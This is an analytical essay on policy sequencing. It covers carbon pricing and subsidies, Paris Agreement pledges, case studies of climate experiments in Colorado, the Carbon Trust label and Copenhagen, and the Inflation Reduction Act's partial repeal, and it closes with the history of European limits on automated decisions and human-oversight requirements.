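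Political scientists reply that an efficient policy does no good if it cannot pass, so many of them would start with subsidies. Biber, who shares this view, concedes in Legal Planet's *Step-by-Step* that subsidies cost more as they succeed. For instance, subsidies for electric cars go mainly to well-off buyers, while taxpayers in general pay for them. A government will eventually have to restrict the subsidies or switch to market-based policies, and by then the recipients may be strong enough to stop it.

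Pahle and colleagues give examples of lock-in that have little to do with subsidies. Regulators often set strict standards for new plants and exempt old ones, and these exemptions have proved hard to withdraw. Carbon pricing can also create lock-in if it encourages power companies to replace coal with natural gas. The switch cuts emissions at first, but the owners of the new gas plants and pipelines may then resist deeper cuts. Concessions can be reversed, however. European governments at first gave power companies free permits but later made them buy permits at auction.

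One of their proposals for reconciling the two camps is a minimum carbon price. Subsidies and quotas reduce the demand for permits, which lowers the price, and a minimum keeps it from falling too far. California has a minimum, and recent auctions there have sold permits at that price, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *California's Carbon Market Changed This Year* (2026). Without it, the state's carbon price would presumably be lower.

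The 2026 rules have divided economists too. Danny Cullenward, who sits on a committee that advises on the market, thinks they have set up the market's politics to "get worse and not better over time". Meredith Fowlie of the University of California, Berkeley, considers the programme imperfect but says it still discourages emissions and raises money. Steve Hilton, one of the two candidates for governor in November 2026, said before the election that he would move to suspend the market. CARB has promised more workshops and evaluation before it issues any allowances from the new pool, so it can still change the terms before refiners come to depend on them.

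## The Paris Agreement and three local experiments

Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each country writes its own climate pledge, called a nationally determined contribution (NDC), and submits a new one every five years. Each pledge must go further than the one before, as The Tribune's *Climate pledges put world off track* (2026) explains. Countries also hold a global stocktake every five years to review their joint progress towards keeping warming well below 2°C and, if possible, to 1.5°C. The first ended in Dubai in 2023, and the next is due in 2028, according to National Herald's *World must cut emissions by 18 pc by 2030*.

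A country that falls short faces no penalty. The agreement has a compliance committee, which must be "non-adversarial and non-punitive". The earlier Kyoto Protocol was tougher on paper, since a country that missed its target had to make up the excess emissions in the next period, plus another 30%. Canada, which was on course to miss its target by a wide margin, announced in 2011 that it was leaving.

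British Columbia's carbon tax fixed the date and size of each increase, whereas the Paris Agreement fixes only the dates for new pledges. How much a government adds to its pledge depends on domestic politics, so the agreement works as a ratchet only if something happens between rounds to make governments willing to promise more.

### What the 2025 round delivered

Pledges for 2035 were due in 2025, and many arrived late. By the end of August 2026, the UN had received 127 new pledges, representing 154 parties (the EU submits a single pledge for itself and its 27 members). If governments carry them out, global emissions in 2035 will be only 6% below their 2019 level, according to The Straits Times' *World's climate pledges would cut emissions a tenth of what's needed* (2026). The cut rises to 9% if governments also meet their conditional targets, which usually depend on foreign money or technology.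 Limiting warming to 1.5°C would take a cut of about 60%, and staying below 2°C would take 37%. *The new NDCs for 2035*, a report from earlier in 2026 by the Dutch government agency PBL, puts the cut from the pledges slightly higher, at 8–9%, or 11–12% with conditional targets.

The year before, the UN climate secretariat's *2025 NDC Synthesis Report* (UNFCCC, 2025) had projected a better result, with emissions from the first 64 parties to submit new pledges falling to 17% below 2019 levels by 2035. That was also 6% below what the same parties had promised for 2030. The new pledges went further than the old ones, at least in the weak sense of setting a lower level for a later year, but they came from only about a third of the agreement's members.

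Globally, the latest round of pledges was weaker than the one before. The International Energy Agency (IEA) compares the annual change in energy-related carbon dioxide emissions implied by each round in *The new round of NDCs does not imply stronger annual emissions reductions*. The first pledges, in 2016, implied growth of 0.6% a year. The revised pledges that countries brought to Glasgow in 2021 implied a fall of about 1% a year until 2030. The new ones imply growth of 0.4% a year until 2035, or a fall of 0.3% a year if conditional targets are included. Over eleven years, emissions would rise by about 4.5% at the first rate and fall by about 3% at the second.

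Some of the reversal occurred because the United States left the agreement in January 2026 and the IEA removed the US pledge from the total. But the total can also worsen without anyone breaking the rules. Developing economies' new pledges imply that their emissions will grow by 2.6% a year, slightly less than the 2.7% in their previous pledges. Each of these countries could improve on its last pledge while their combined emissions kept rising.

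The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) converts pledges and policies into expected warming by 2100 in its annual Emissions Gap Report.

| Edition of the report | If current policies continue | If countries fulfil their pledges |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 3.1°C | 2.6–2.8°C |
| 2025 | 2.8°C | 2.3–2.5°C |
| 2026 | 2.8°C | 2.6°C |

Changes in method and data make the trend hard to read. UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025) attributed 0.1°C of that year's improvement to updated methods and judged that the new pledges had "barely moved the needle". NDTV's *World On Track For 2.6 Degrees Celsius Warming This Century* (2026) reported that a co-author of the 2026 report blamed the worse outlook on the American withdrawal and on upward revisions to past emissions.

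The gap between what governments promise and what their policies would achieve appeared to narrow in 2026, largely because UNEP had replaced the American pledge with current American policy, according to Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026). If countries also met their separate net-zero targets, warming would reach about 2.1°C. UNEP now considers it impossible to avoid passing 1.5°C. To keep the overshoot as small as possible, emissions would have to fall 45% below their 2025 level by 2035, but the pledges would cut them by 11–15%, according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026).

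The stocktake has influenced what governments write in their pledges. Down To Earth's *Global emissions curve is bending downward* reports that 88% of the pledges in the UN's 2025 report referred to the results of the first stocktake. The best-known result was a call to move away from fossil fuels, and disagreement over that phrase helped to block the main text at the COP31 climate summit in Antalya in November 2026. Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) reports that the EU, the UK and several vulnerable countries rejected a proposed "pact" because it lacked clear language on fossil fuels. Chatterjee and Kung (2026), in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, blame the EU for insisting on the phrase. Governments also failed to agree on guidance about what pledges should contain, and left the question to the next summit.

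More happened outside the formal talks, where about 80 countries endorsed a 2035 target for electricity to supply 35% of the energy consumers use, and growing groups of countries backed "roadmaps" for leaving fossil fuels behind.

### Paris as a catalyst

Bernstein and Hoffmann (2018), in *The politics of decarbonization and the catalytic impact of subnational climate experiments*, call the Paris Agreement a "catalytic mechanism", meant to set off and speed up changes in many places at once. Its lack of penalties looks like a weakness to people who see climate change as a cost for countries to divide, but Bernstein and Hoffmann think the agreement reflects a different idea of the problem.

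The obstacle, in their view, is carbon lock-in. A city burns fossil fuels because of its layout, its residents' habits, the companies with influence at city hall and the technology on sale. National energy policy helps keep the city that way, and cities that depend on cars and gas boilers make national policy harder to change. Emissions are a symptom of these connections. But if each part holds the others in place, changing one may make the others easier to change.

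Bernstein and Hoffmann therefore study "climate governance experiments", in which a city, state, company or campaign group deliberately tries a new way of steering people off fossil fuels. Few are experiments in the scientific sense, with a control group. One survey they cite counted 627 of them in 100 cities. Other researchers ask how much of the gap between national pledges and the Paris goals such projects could fill. Bernstein and Hoffmann ask instead how each project affects the politics of the place that tries it and of places connected to it.

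Bernstein and Hoffmann restate the argument in a book chapter, *Decarbonisation*, and call the global commons the "wrong perspective" for the task. A city that rebuilds its heating network is trying to change itself, and it has reasons to do so whether or not other cities follow. This helps explain why so many places act without waiting for a global deal. But free riding remains a concern, one that helped heavy industry win concessions in Germany and California.

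### Three mechanisms

Normalization is a change in what people regard as proper behaviour. Campaigners can bring it about by arguing for a new standard, but people can also come to believe in something because they already do it. Bernstein and Hoffmann give the example of Waterfront Toronto, a public agency that set green building standards for anyone developing its land. Developers of private plots across the street did not have to follow these standards, but they were selling to the same buyers and felt pressure to match them. Large companies, including Microsoft and Exxon, have similarly begun to include an assumed future carbon price in their business plans, so a real one will be less of a shock to them.

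Capacity building gives people the money, skills or institutions to act differently. A Californian registry developed methods for counting greenhouse gases, and city networks, other American states and the national governments of the United States and Brazil later drew on those methods instead of starting from scratch.

Meckling and colleagues discuss coalition building, or gathering allies who will defend a policy. Bernstein and Hoffmann add that a coalition's membership can change an initiative's purpose. SMART 2020, a campaign to cut urban emissions with information technology, began by recruiting technology companies. When the companies found no market for their products, the campaign turned to city governments as customers. Critics then complained that "smart cities" gave residents too little say, and open-data groups and social enterprises brought that concern into the coalition.

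The mechanisms can support each other. For example, a campaign that makes cycling normal may recruit shopkeepers more easily. The mechanisms can also conflict, and Bernstein and Hoffmann do not offer a rule for predicting which will happen.

### Scaling, entrenchment and direction

If these mechanisms work, an initiative may scale, which can happen in three ways.

| Form of scaling | What happens | Example |
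|---|---|---|
| Simple | The initiative gains members, money, territory or activities | The C40 network of large cities began as the C20 |
| Self-organized | The initiative creates openings for others around it | Sellers of voluntary carbon offsets created work for registries, accountants and standard-setters |
| Modular | People elsewhere deliberately copy it | Cities formed one climate network after another on similar lines |

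An initiative that spreads may still not last. One of Bernstein and Hoffmann's examples is Ontario's carbon market, which was short-lived. Their account of entrenchment uses four path-dependent processes taken from work by Levin, Bernstein and colleagues.

They then ask where the initiative is taking the system it targets. It can reinforce the fossil-fuel system, either by strengthening it or by having no effect on it. It can improve the system, so that people still depend on fossil fuels but burn them more efficiently and emit less. Or it can start to replace the system. The first category is awkward because it groups harmless failures with policies that make matters worse.

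Scaling and entrenchment are necessary for replacement, but Bernstein and Hoffmann stress that they are not sufficient. An initiative can attract members, inspire imitators and become very hard to repeal while strengthening what it set out to change. Such an initiative may be succeeding by every ordinary measure, unlike the inefficient policies behind Pahle and colleagues' "bad lock-in", so its supporters have little reason to notice the problem.

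Human-oversight requirements could follow the same course. Suppose nominal oversight, in which employees approve an AI system's decisions in batches, spread from banks to hospitals and then to other employers. The practice would have scaled, and the staff and software built around it would make it hard to remove. It might also make companies more comfortable delegating decisions to AI, because they could point to a person who had approved them.

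### Colorado and natural gas

In 2007 Colorado, which later passed one of the first broad American laws on AI, launched a set of renewable energy policies called the New Energy Economy. Environmentalists, some rural landowners and some unions backed it, but Governor Bill Ritter needed more allies to raise the share of electricity that had to come from renewable sources from 10% to 30%. His side found them by splitting the fossil-fuel industry. According to Bernstein and Hoffmann, the programme counted natural gas as renewable by 2009, which gave gas producers a reason to support it while it threatened coal.

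The move worked politically, in that the programme survived a change of governor and was still shaping the state's energy politics years later. Replacing coal with gas also cuts emissions, since a gas-fired power station releases roughly half as much carbon dioxide for the same electricity. But the programme had begun with wind and solar power and now helped to make gas production central to the state's economy. Bernstein and Hoffmann conclude that it improved the fossil-fuel system at best and may have reinforced it. They also quote a more favourable interpretation from the political scientist Michele Betsill, who thought a coalition with gas might be a "short-cut" to stronger action later.

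Colorado did take stronger action. In 2019 it set targets to cut emissions to 50% below 2005 levels by 2030 and 90% below by 2050, and in 2023 it changed the 2050 target to net zero. Another 2019 law required the state's oil and gas regulator, whose mission had been to foster production, to protect health, safety and the environment.

This sequence fits Betsill's hope, but it is weak evidence that the deal with gas producers helped. Democrats had just won control of the whole state government, which is a simpler explanation. The industry fought the law on its regulator. In 2018 it had also paid for the campaign against Proposition 112, which would have kept new wells at least 2,500 feet from homes, and voters rejected it by about 55% to 45%. The test that Pahle and colleagues propose requires identifying an obstacle that the gas coalition removed, and the obvious candidate, the industry's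 opposition, was still there.

### The Carbon Trust's label

In 2008, the Carbon Trust, a body sponsored by the British government, developed a label showing the greenhouse gas emissions from making and transporting a product. The label's designers expected shoppers to choose the product with the lower number, and manufacturers to compete for their business.

Shoppers mostly ignored the label. A carbon footprint in grams is hard to use unless similar products show one too, so the label would have become more useful as more companies joined, but too few did. Tesco, Britain's largest supermarket chain, had promised in 2007 to label everything it sold. It gave up in 2012, complaining that each product took months of work and that other retailers had not followed.

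Calculating the footprints turned out to be more valuable than printing them on labels. To produce a footprint, a company had to trace emissions through its factories and suppliers, and many found places to cut them. France, Japan, South Korea and Thailand borrowed parts of the Carbon Trust's method for their own labels. Bernstein and Hoffmann classify the result as an improvement, because companies emitted less per product without necessarily giving up fossil fuels.

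The method has lasted better than the original plan. The International Organization for Standardization published a full standard for product footprints in 2018, and the Carbon Trust still certifies footprints. Some brands have returned to labelling, including the meat substitute Quorn in 2020, but most food in British shops has no carbon figure on it.

The label built capacity without much of a constituency, because shoppers gained nothing they would campaign to keep. If a government later makes reporting compulsory, a company that already measures its emissions can comply more cheaply, which would lower a barrier to stricter policy. But Bernstein and Hoffmann do not trace any such law to the label, and a company that measures its emissions well may still lobby against limits on them.

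### Copenhagen's 2025 target

In 2009 Copenhagen set a goal of becoming carbon neutral by 2025, with an interim target of cutting emissions by 20% from 2005 levels by 2015. The plan covered the whole city, including its energy supply, transport and buildings, not just the council's own operations. Copenhagen was the only one of the three cases that Bernstein and Hoffmann thought might be replacing the fossil-fuel system.

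They put most weight on normalization. City officials told businesses that a green city meant economic growth, and told residents that sustainable living was the good life. Climate policy gradually merged with ordinary economic and urban planning. Copenhagen also promoted its methods and companies abroad, through the C40 network and a 2014 agreement to set up a Danish clean-technology hub in New York. As foreign interest grew, the plan became more a matter of local pride, and more Danish companies gained a commercial interest in it.

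In August 2022 Copenhagen conceded that it would miss its target of becoming carbon neutral by 2025, after the company that runs its Amager Bakke waste incinerator failed to qualify for state money to capture the plant's carbon dioxide. By its own count, the city had cut its emissions by well over half since 2005, mainly because its electricity and heating had moved from coal to wind power and wood. That count treats burning wood as carbon neutral and omits emissions from making goods that residents buy from elsewhere.

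The incinerator is a small example of lock-in. It opened in 2017, supplies heat and electricity to tens of thousands of homes, and has imported rubbish to use its capacity. Copenhagen and the four neighbouring municipalities that own it cannot easily close it, even though the rubbish it burns includes plastic made from fossil fuels.

After missing the target, the city still adopted a new climate plan, which aims by 2035 to remove more greenhouse gas than the city emits. This gives some support to Bernstein and Hoffmann's claim that the goal had become part of normal politics, since the missed target was a good excuse for the council to drop it. But public approval could not get the carbon capture plant built, because the plant needed money and permission from outside the city.

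### What the framework can tell in advance

Bernstein and Hoffmann present their framework as a way to follow an initiative's trajectory, not to prescribe or predict transformation. They recommend reasoning forward from an intervention to the ways it might unfold, then watching what happens. They chose the three cases to illustrate the three trajectories, so the cases do not test whether the mechanisms cause the outcomes. A proper test would compare successful decarbonization with failures, and they point out that no large-scale successes exist yet. They put question marks in the headings of the Colorado and Copenhagen cases.

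Their indicators are easier to apply to an initiative's growth than to its direction. The signs of scaling and entrenchment are whether an initiative has gained members or resources, whether others have copied it, and whether it has become harder to reverse. Colorado's programme would have scored well in 2010 because it had a broader coalition and a higher renewable target. An observer would have seen the problem only by also asking what the new members wanted the programme to count as clean energy.

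## The US Inflation Reduction Act and its partial repeal

President Biden signed the Inflation Reduction Act on 16 August 2022. It offered tax credits to companies and households that built, made or bought low-carbon technology. *How the Inflation Reduction Act May Take a Similar Path* (Hogg, 2025) points out that no Republican in Congress voted for it. Its supporters expected the investment to win some Republicans over later, which makes the act a good test of Meckling and colleagues' claim that subsidies build a coalition able to defend climate policy and then extend it. In July 2025 a Republican Congress ended many of the credits early.

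### The credits and the bet behind them

A tax credit reduces the claimant's tax bill dollar for dollar. A company that built a wind farm, a solar plant or another zero-carbon generator could claim 30% of the cost if it met rules on wages and apprenticeships, or it could instead claim a credit for each unit of electricity. Manufacturers earned a credit for every battery cell, solar panel or turbine part they made in the United States. A household could claim up to $7,500 for a new electric car and 30% of the cost of rooftop solar panels. Further credits went to nuclear plants, hydrogen producers, makers of low-carbon fuel and companies that captured carbon dioxide.

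Like the German feed-in tariff, most of the credits had no overall limit, so the cost depended on how many people claimed them. The Congressional Budget Office first expected the electricity credits to cost $161 billion over ten years and the manufacturing credits $37 billion (Gazmararian, Jensen and Tingley 2026, *Why Biden-era clean energy investment policies had limited political returns*). By January 2025, estimates for all the act's clean energy tax incentives ran as high as $730 billion (Mihan and Fankhauser 2025, *Who will oppose a repeal of the Inflation Reduction Act’s clean energy*). Republicans were already using the growing cost as an argument against the act, for example in *A Laundry List of Bad Ideas* (2024), from Senator Thune's office.

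Companies announced more than $843 billion of clean energy investment between the act's passage and the spring of 2025 but had spent only $321 billion of it, according to The Daily Climate's *Republicans push to repeal clean energy tax breaks, putting companies in limbo*, which summarizes New York Times reporting. Districts with Republican representatives had received about 80% of the investment, according to Energy Central's *Inflation Reduction Act Repeal Would Hand Billions To America's Economic Competitors*.

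Supporters of the Act hoped that new factories would give communities in many regions a stake in clean energy, and that a coalition from both parties would then press for stronger policy. Jane Flegal, a former White House climate official, set out this reasoning in a 2023 essay for the Roosevelt Institute. Frank Maisano, who works for a Washington law and lobbying firm, predicted that projects in Republican districts would make repeal "a constituent issue", according to Bracewell (2025). There were signs that he was right. In August 2024, 18 House Republicans asked their leaders to keep the Act's tax credits, and Mihan and Fankhauser identified 32 who might oppose a full repeal.

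### What Congress ended and what it kept

President Trump signed the One Big Beautiful Bill Act on 4 July 2025. It made his 2017 tax cuts permanent and used savings from cutting the climate credits to cover part of the cost.

| Credit | Main recipients | Under the 2025 law |
|---|---|---|
| Electric cars | Buyers, and indirectly carmakers | Ended on 30 September 2025 |
| Rooftop solar and home efficiency | Homeowners and installers | Ended on 31 December 2025 |
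| Wind and solar plants | Developers and their investors | Only for projects that start construction by 4 July 2026 or are running by the end of 2027 |
| Hydrogen | Energy and industrial gas companies | Only for projects that start construction before 2028, instead of before 2033 |
| Factories | Makers of batteries, solar panels and other parts | Ends after 2027 for wind parts; phases out from 2030 to 2032 for most others, as before |
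| New nuclear, geothermal and storage | Utilities and developers | Full credit for projects that start construction by the end of 2033 |
| Existing nuclear plants | Nuclear operators | Runs to the end of 2032, as before |
| Carbon capture | Oil, ethanol and industrial companies | Kept, with a higher rate for carbon dioxide used to extract oil |
| Low-carbon fuels | Fuel producers and the farmers who supply them | Extended from 2027 to 2029 |

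EHN's *Renewable energy lobbyists spend millions to fight GOP rollback of climate incentives* reports that developers also kept the right to sell their credits to other taxpayers. A new company that owes little tax depends on such sales to get any money from a credit.

The constituency fought the repeal. The American Clean Power Association, the main trade group for wind and solar developers, increased its lobbying spending from $510,000 in the first quarter of 2025 to $3.8 million in the second, according to Axios (2025). *‘Fight of our lives’* (Cama, 2025) describes a rally the solar industry held beside the Capitol the morning after the Senate published its draft. Technology companies, the largest buyers of clean power, lobbied too. A separate business delegation included a brewer and a company that removes carbon dioxide from the air, according to E&E News' *Companies swarm Capitol Hill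 to save energy tax credits*.

Their allies in Congress voted for the bill anyway. Of the 20 districts due to receive the most investment under the manufacturing credit, 17 had Republican representatives, and The Spokesman-Review reported that all 17 supported the bill. Fourteen of the 18 Republicans who had signed the 2024 letter were still in the House that July, and all 14 voted yes, as did John Curtis, a signatory who had moved to the Senate. Senator Thom Tillis, who had defended the credits in a separate letter, voted no, but he mainly objected to cuts in Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes.

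The House passed the final bill by 218 votes to 214, and the vice-president broke a tie in the Senate. Two more Republican defections in the House, or one in the Senate, would have defeated it. Only two House Republicans voted no, so nearly all of the 32 in Mihan and Fankhauser's forecast must have voted yes, but that forecast concerned a full repeal, which Congress never attempted.

### Who kept their credits

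Households lost their credits first. Millions of people could have claimed them, but few had a reason to organise to defend a discount on a car they might buy in 2028. The coalition argument would predict this, but not the losses of wind and solar developers, who had a great deal at stake and spent record sums on lobbying.

The recipients who did better mostly had older ties to the Republican Party or to the regions it represents. Axios found in disclosure filings that, in the first quarter of 2025, the American Petroleum Institute lobbied on incentives for hydrogen, carbon capture and clean fuels, while the power company Constellation lobbied to preserve the nuclear credits. Most of these incentives survived, but the hydrogen credit was shortened by five years despite the oil industry's lobbying. Factories also kept most of their support, so a company can still earn a credit for making solar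 panels in Georgia after the credit for installing them in a solar farm ends. Investment in Republican districts may therefore have protected some of the act.

Cost could also explain the pattern. Developers were building far more wind and solar than nuclear or geothermal, so ending the wind and solar credits saved much more money. As with German solar power, the subsidies had become expensive because they succeeded, which gave Congress more reason to cut them.

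For sequencing, it matters which policies the companies that kept their subsidies will support next. The 2022 act contained one small penalty, a fee on methane leaks from large oil and gas facilities. In early 2025 Congress struck down the rule that put the fee into effect, and the July law postponed the fee to 2034. Oil companies lobbied on the measure to strike down the rule while their trade group was lobbying on the carbon capture credit. *The Decarbonization Bargain* (2024), a study of American, German and British industry, describes how carmakers, utilities and heavy industry came to accept climate goals in return for public money, and predicts that most of them will remain opposed to carbon pricing. Subsidies may win such companies' support only for more subsidies.

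### Why the coalition did not hold

The simplest explanation is that the act had too little time to build political support. Only 27 months passed between its signing and the 2024 election, and by the following spring companies had spent less than 40% of the money they had announced. Factories that had not yet been built had no workers who might complain to a member of Congress. The Affordable Care Act, which Hogg compares with the climate law, had been in force for seven years when a Republican attempt to repeal it failed by one Senate vote in 2017.

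But the health law also differed in that people with subsidized insurance know where it comes from, whereas a worker in a battery factory gets a wage from a private company. To find out whether people connected such projects to the act, Gazmararian and colleagues surveyed 5,026 American adults in 2024 and compared those who lived near new projects with others in the same state. The people living nearest were about 6 to 7 percentage points more likely to have noticed a project, but no more likely to hold Biden responsible for clean energy investment, even where the factory was already operating. The surveys were large enough to rule out an effect of more than about 7 points, but not a small one.

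DeSmith reports in *For policymakers, standing behind the curtain comes with risks* that 49% of respondents nationwide considered their governor responsible for clean energy investment, while 41% named Biden. The question asked about investment "in your state", which may have favoured governors. But public statements about 327 manufacturing projects showed a similar bias. Governors commented more often than the Biden administration did, and companies thanked state and local officials more often than the president. Republican governors spoke about 59% of the projects in their states and never credited Biden.

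The election results are consistent with these surveys. *Green Industrial Policy in the Voting Booth* (Miao, Finnegan and Andersson, 2026), a preprint not yet peer reviewed, compared counties that received investment because of the act with similar counties that did not. It found no consistent reward or punishment in the 2024 elections for president, Congress or governor. More direct benefits might not have helped much either. *Solar Panels and Political Attitudes* followed households in Germany, Switzerland and Britain over several years and found that getting solar panels did not change residents' interest in politics, their party or their trust in government, though it did not test whether they would defend a solar subsidy.

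Human-oversight requirements could have the same weakness. If a bank officer approves a loan that an AI system had rejected, the applicant may never learn that a law required the officer to review the file.

Companies know which credits they claim, so voters' ignorance cannot explain why companies failed to save them. Gazmararian and colleagues think that green spending is more likely to work through organised interests than through voters. But many companies wanted other things from the same bill. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) urged senators to make three other tax breaks permanent, for research spending, investment in equipment and interest payments. The American Petroleum Institute wanted Congress to repeal the 15% minimum tax that the 2022 act had imposed on large corporations.

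Suppose a manufacturer stood to lose $20 million a year in energy credits and gain $50 million from faster write-offs on its equipment. It would lobby to keep the credits but still want the bill to pass. The evidence that firms reasoned this way is indirect. The Chamber speaks for many businesses that never received an energy credit, and the requests in its letter don't show what its members would have given up. For companies that only built wind and solar farms, the other tax cuts probably did not make up for the lost credits.

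Party loyalty explains the votes best. The House Majority Whip's *Overall Support* page promoted the bill as a way to deliver Trump's agenda and end the "Green New Scam". Jason Grumet, head of the American Clean Power Association, later admitted that the industry had underestimated "the intensity of the desire to undo" anything Biden had done, E&E News reported. Three years before the Inflation Reduction Act passed, Trachtman (2019) argued in *Building Climate Policy in the States* that intense partisanship leaves climate policies more exposed to a backlash.

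The form of the bill made loyalty easier because members never had to vote on the energy credits alone. A Republican with a battery factory in the district had to choose between the whole of Trump's programme and none of it. Republicans from New York and New Jersey used the leverage that narrow majorities gave them to win a larger deduction for state and local taxes. But most Republicans with concerns about the bill avoided drawing red lines because the margins were so tight, according to Climate Power's *Tech Industry Fights to Save Clean-Energy Tax Credits*, which reproduces a Wall Street Journal article. The members who had defended the energy credits wanted changes to the bill but were not willing to sink it to get them.

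Who received Biden's tax credits and how much the credits cost explain why some survived and others did not, a difference that party loyalty does not explain. More time might have strengthened the coalition, but the law would still have needed Republicans willing to vote against their own president.

### What a delay costs

Even if the subsidies had lasted, the United States would still have needed a stricter policy later. *Modelling the impacts of policy sequencing on energy decarbonization* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, including Meckling, 2026) estimates how much stricter. The researchers used GCAM-USA, a computer model of energy supply and demand in each of the 50 states, which calculates the prices at which supply meets demand every five years until 2050. They chose when subsidies ("carrots") and an economy-wide carbon price (the "stick") would apply, then calculated how high the carbon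 price would have to be to keep total emissions the same under every sequence.

The dates below come from *Policy Sequencing Towards Long-Term, Deep Decarbonization* (Peng, 2026), and the results come from *What About Emissions?* (Peng). They apply to a target of cutting energy emissions by 80% by 2050.

| Path | Subsidies | Carbon price | Carbon price needed in 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stick only | None | 2025–2050 | The benchmark |
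| Carrots, then a quick stick | 2020–2030 | 2035–2050 | 11% higher |
| Carrots, then a slow stick | 2020–2040 | 2045–2050 | Up to 40% higher |
| Interrupted carrots, then a slow stick | 2020, then 2030–2040 | 2045–2050 | 67% higher |

If the stick-only path needed a price of $200 a tonne in 2050, the other three would need about $222, $280 and $334. Luo and colleagues conclude that a government that starts with subsidies still needs a later penalty of similar size. That is a fair description of the quick path, where the price is 11% higher than on the stick-only path, but it understates the other two, where the price is 40% and 67% higher.

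Subsidies work well at first, cutting emissions by 32% between 2015 and 2030 if they are steady and by 24% if they stop and start. But without a carbon price they do not achieve deep cuts by 2050, because they make clean technology cheaper without making oil and gas more expensive. People buy more electric cars and build more solar farms, but much of the economy still uses a lot of oil and gas. Faster innovation would lower the carbon price needed later but would not eliminate the need for one.

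Peng calls the Inflation Reduction Act an "incomplete sequence", and the repeal resembles the model's interrupted path. But the model cannot show whether the sequence would have been completed, because the researchers simply assumed that a carbon price would begin in 2035 on the quick path. The model does not include voters, lobbyists or elections, so it can calculate how large a penalty the country would need but not how likely Congress is to pass one.

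That limits what a government can learn from the comparison with the stick-only path. Suppose a carbon price has a 5% chance of passing now and a 30% chance after ten years of subsidies. Most people who want the carbon price would accept an 11% higher one for those odds. If the subsidies leave the odds at 5%, the delay is a pure loss. The case for sequencing depends on these probabilities, which have to be estimated from political evidence. Peng also doubts that a government would accept the 67% increase, and thinks it would more plausibly settle for weaker targets.

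The model does give some indirect political evidence by showing which industries survive on each path. Large oil and gas industries would still be there to oppose a carbon price in 2035. Peng's slides describe a further step that modellers have yet to take, which is to model how subsidies strengthen a green coalition and so change later policies. They would first have to estimate how strong that effect is, and the American experience suggests that it can be weak.

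### Driscoll's case for more time

Some economists called for a return to carbon pricing after the act ran into difficulties. Driscoll (2025), in *Laying Green Groundwork*, replies that the order of policies was right for the United States and that the act needed more time to work. He first points out that household consumption accounted for about 55% of American growth between 2009 and 2019 but only 3% of German growth, which came mostly from exports. American consumption is also unusually carbon-intensive. Americans drive about twice as far as people in 19 other wealthy democracies and have emitted about twice as much carbon per person.

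A carbon price would raise the cost of the spending that drives the economy. Driscoll thinks this is why the last serious attempt, a cap-and-trade bill that the House passed in 2009, failed in the Senate. Subsidies for electric cars, clean power and public transport would gradually make consumption less dependent on fossil fuels, so a later carbon price would cost households less and meet less resistance.

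This mechanism differs from Meckling and colleagues' coalition because it relies on lower costs for ordinary people and does not need them to credit anyone for it. It also avoids the problem that Gazmararian and colleagues found. But it takes longer, since Americans keep their cars for many years. Congress also cancelled the tax credits for electric cars and home improvements before any others. Britain is another awkward case for the theory. In Driscoll's own figures, consumption contributed more to British growth than anything else, yet Britain has priced carbon from power stations and industry since 2005.

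Driscoll wants Congress to reinstate the act in full. Democrats passed it through budget reconciliation, a procedure that lets a bare majority of senators approve tax and spending laws, and Republicans used the same procedure to cut it back. If one party restored the act's tax credits that way, the other could cut them again when it next won power.

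## European limits on automated decisions since 1978

European limits on automated decisions date back to 1978, when France adopted a narrow rule about personality profiles. The Inflation Reduction Act, by comparison, lasted less than three years before Congress cut it back. If human-oversight requirements create constituencies that win stricter requirements, there has been plenty of time for that to happen in Europe.

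### From personality profiles to the GDPR

In March 1974 Le Monde revealed SAFARI, a government plan to link French administrative files through a single identification number. After a public outcry and a commission of inquiry, France passed its law on information technology, files and freedoms on 6 January 1978. Article 2 covered decisions that involved assessing someone's behaviour. Courts could not base such a decision on an automated profile of the person's personality at all. Officials and companies could use a profile, but not as the only basis.

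The law allowed no exceptions, but it covered very little. A computer that calculated a tax bill from a person's income was not assessing behaviour, so Article 2 did not apply to it.

The EU took up the idea in Article 15 of its 1995 Data Protection Directive. When the European Commission drafted the article, it worried, among other things, that officials might give a computer's output too much weight because it looks objective, and so abdicate their own responsibility. But the article applied only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so it did not cover decisions by officials who deferred to the computer.

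Article 15 also let companies automate decisions about contracts, and let governments authorise automated decisions by law, if they offered safeguards such as a chance for people to give their point of view. Each member state had to put the right into its own legislation. Britain required people to object in writing beforehand, or to ask for a new decision within 21 days of learning about an automated one. Lee Bygrave, a law professor in Oslo, has described the right as rarely enforced, poorly understood and easy to get around.

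Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, replaced Article 15 of the 1995 Data Protection Directive in May 2018. It covers any solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects, whether or not the system evaluates someone's personality or conduct. It added explicit consent as a third exception. A company that relies on consent or a contract must let the person obtain human intervention, state their view and contest the decision. Regulators can fine violators up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

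| Rule | What it required | Level of oversight |
|---|---|---|
| French law of 1978, courts | No ruling on behaviour based on an automated personality profile | 4 |
| French law of 1978, officials and companies | No decision on behaviour based only on such a profile | 3 |
| Article 15, 1995 | No significant decision based solely on an automated evaluation of the person, with exceptions for contracts and national laws | 3, but often 2 or lower under the exceptions |
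| Article 22, 2018 | No significant decision based solely on automated processing, with exceptions for contracts, laws and consent | 3, but 2 for contracts and consent |

Over these forty years the rule spread to more countries and more kinds of decision, and it gained serious penalties. This counts as ratcheting out if the French law helped cause it. The rule did not ratchet up, because each new version added exceptions. In 2018 France itself allowed more fully automated administrative decisions. Its Constitutional Council approved the change but barred agencies from relying solely on algorithms that can revise their own rules without the agency's control, which excludes some machine-learning systems.

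### What "solely" leaves out

If a loan officer approves an AI system's proposal to refuse a car loan, the bank can argue that the decision was not solely automated. If the argument succeeds, Article 22 does not apply, and the applicant loses the right to contest the decision that she would have had under it if the refusal had been fully automated.

In guidance finalised in 2018, European data protection authorities tried to stop human review of automated decisions from becoming a formality. They wrote that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and that a token gesture does not count. But an applicant can rarely see what the reviewer did.

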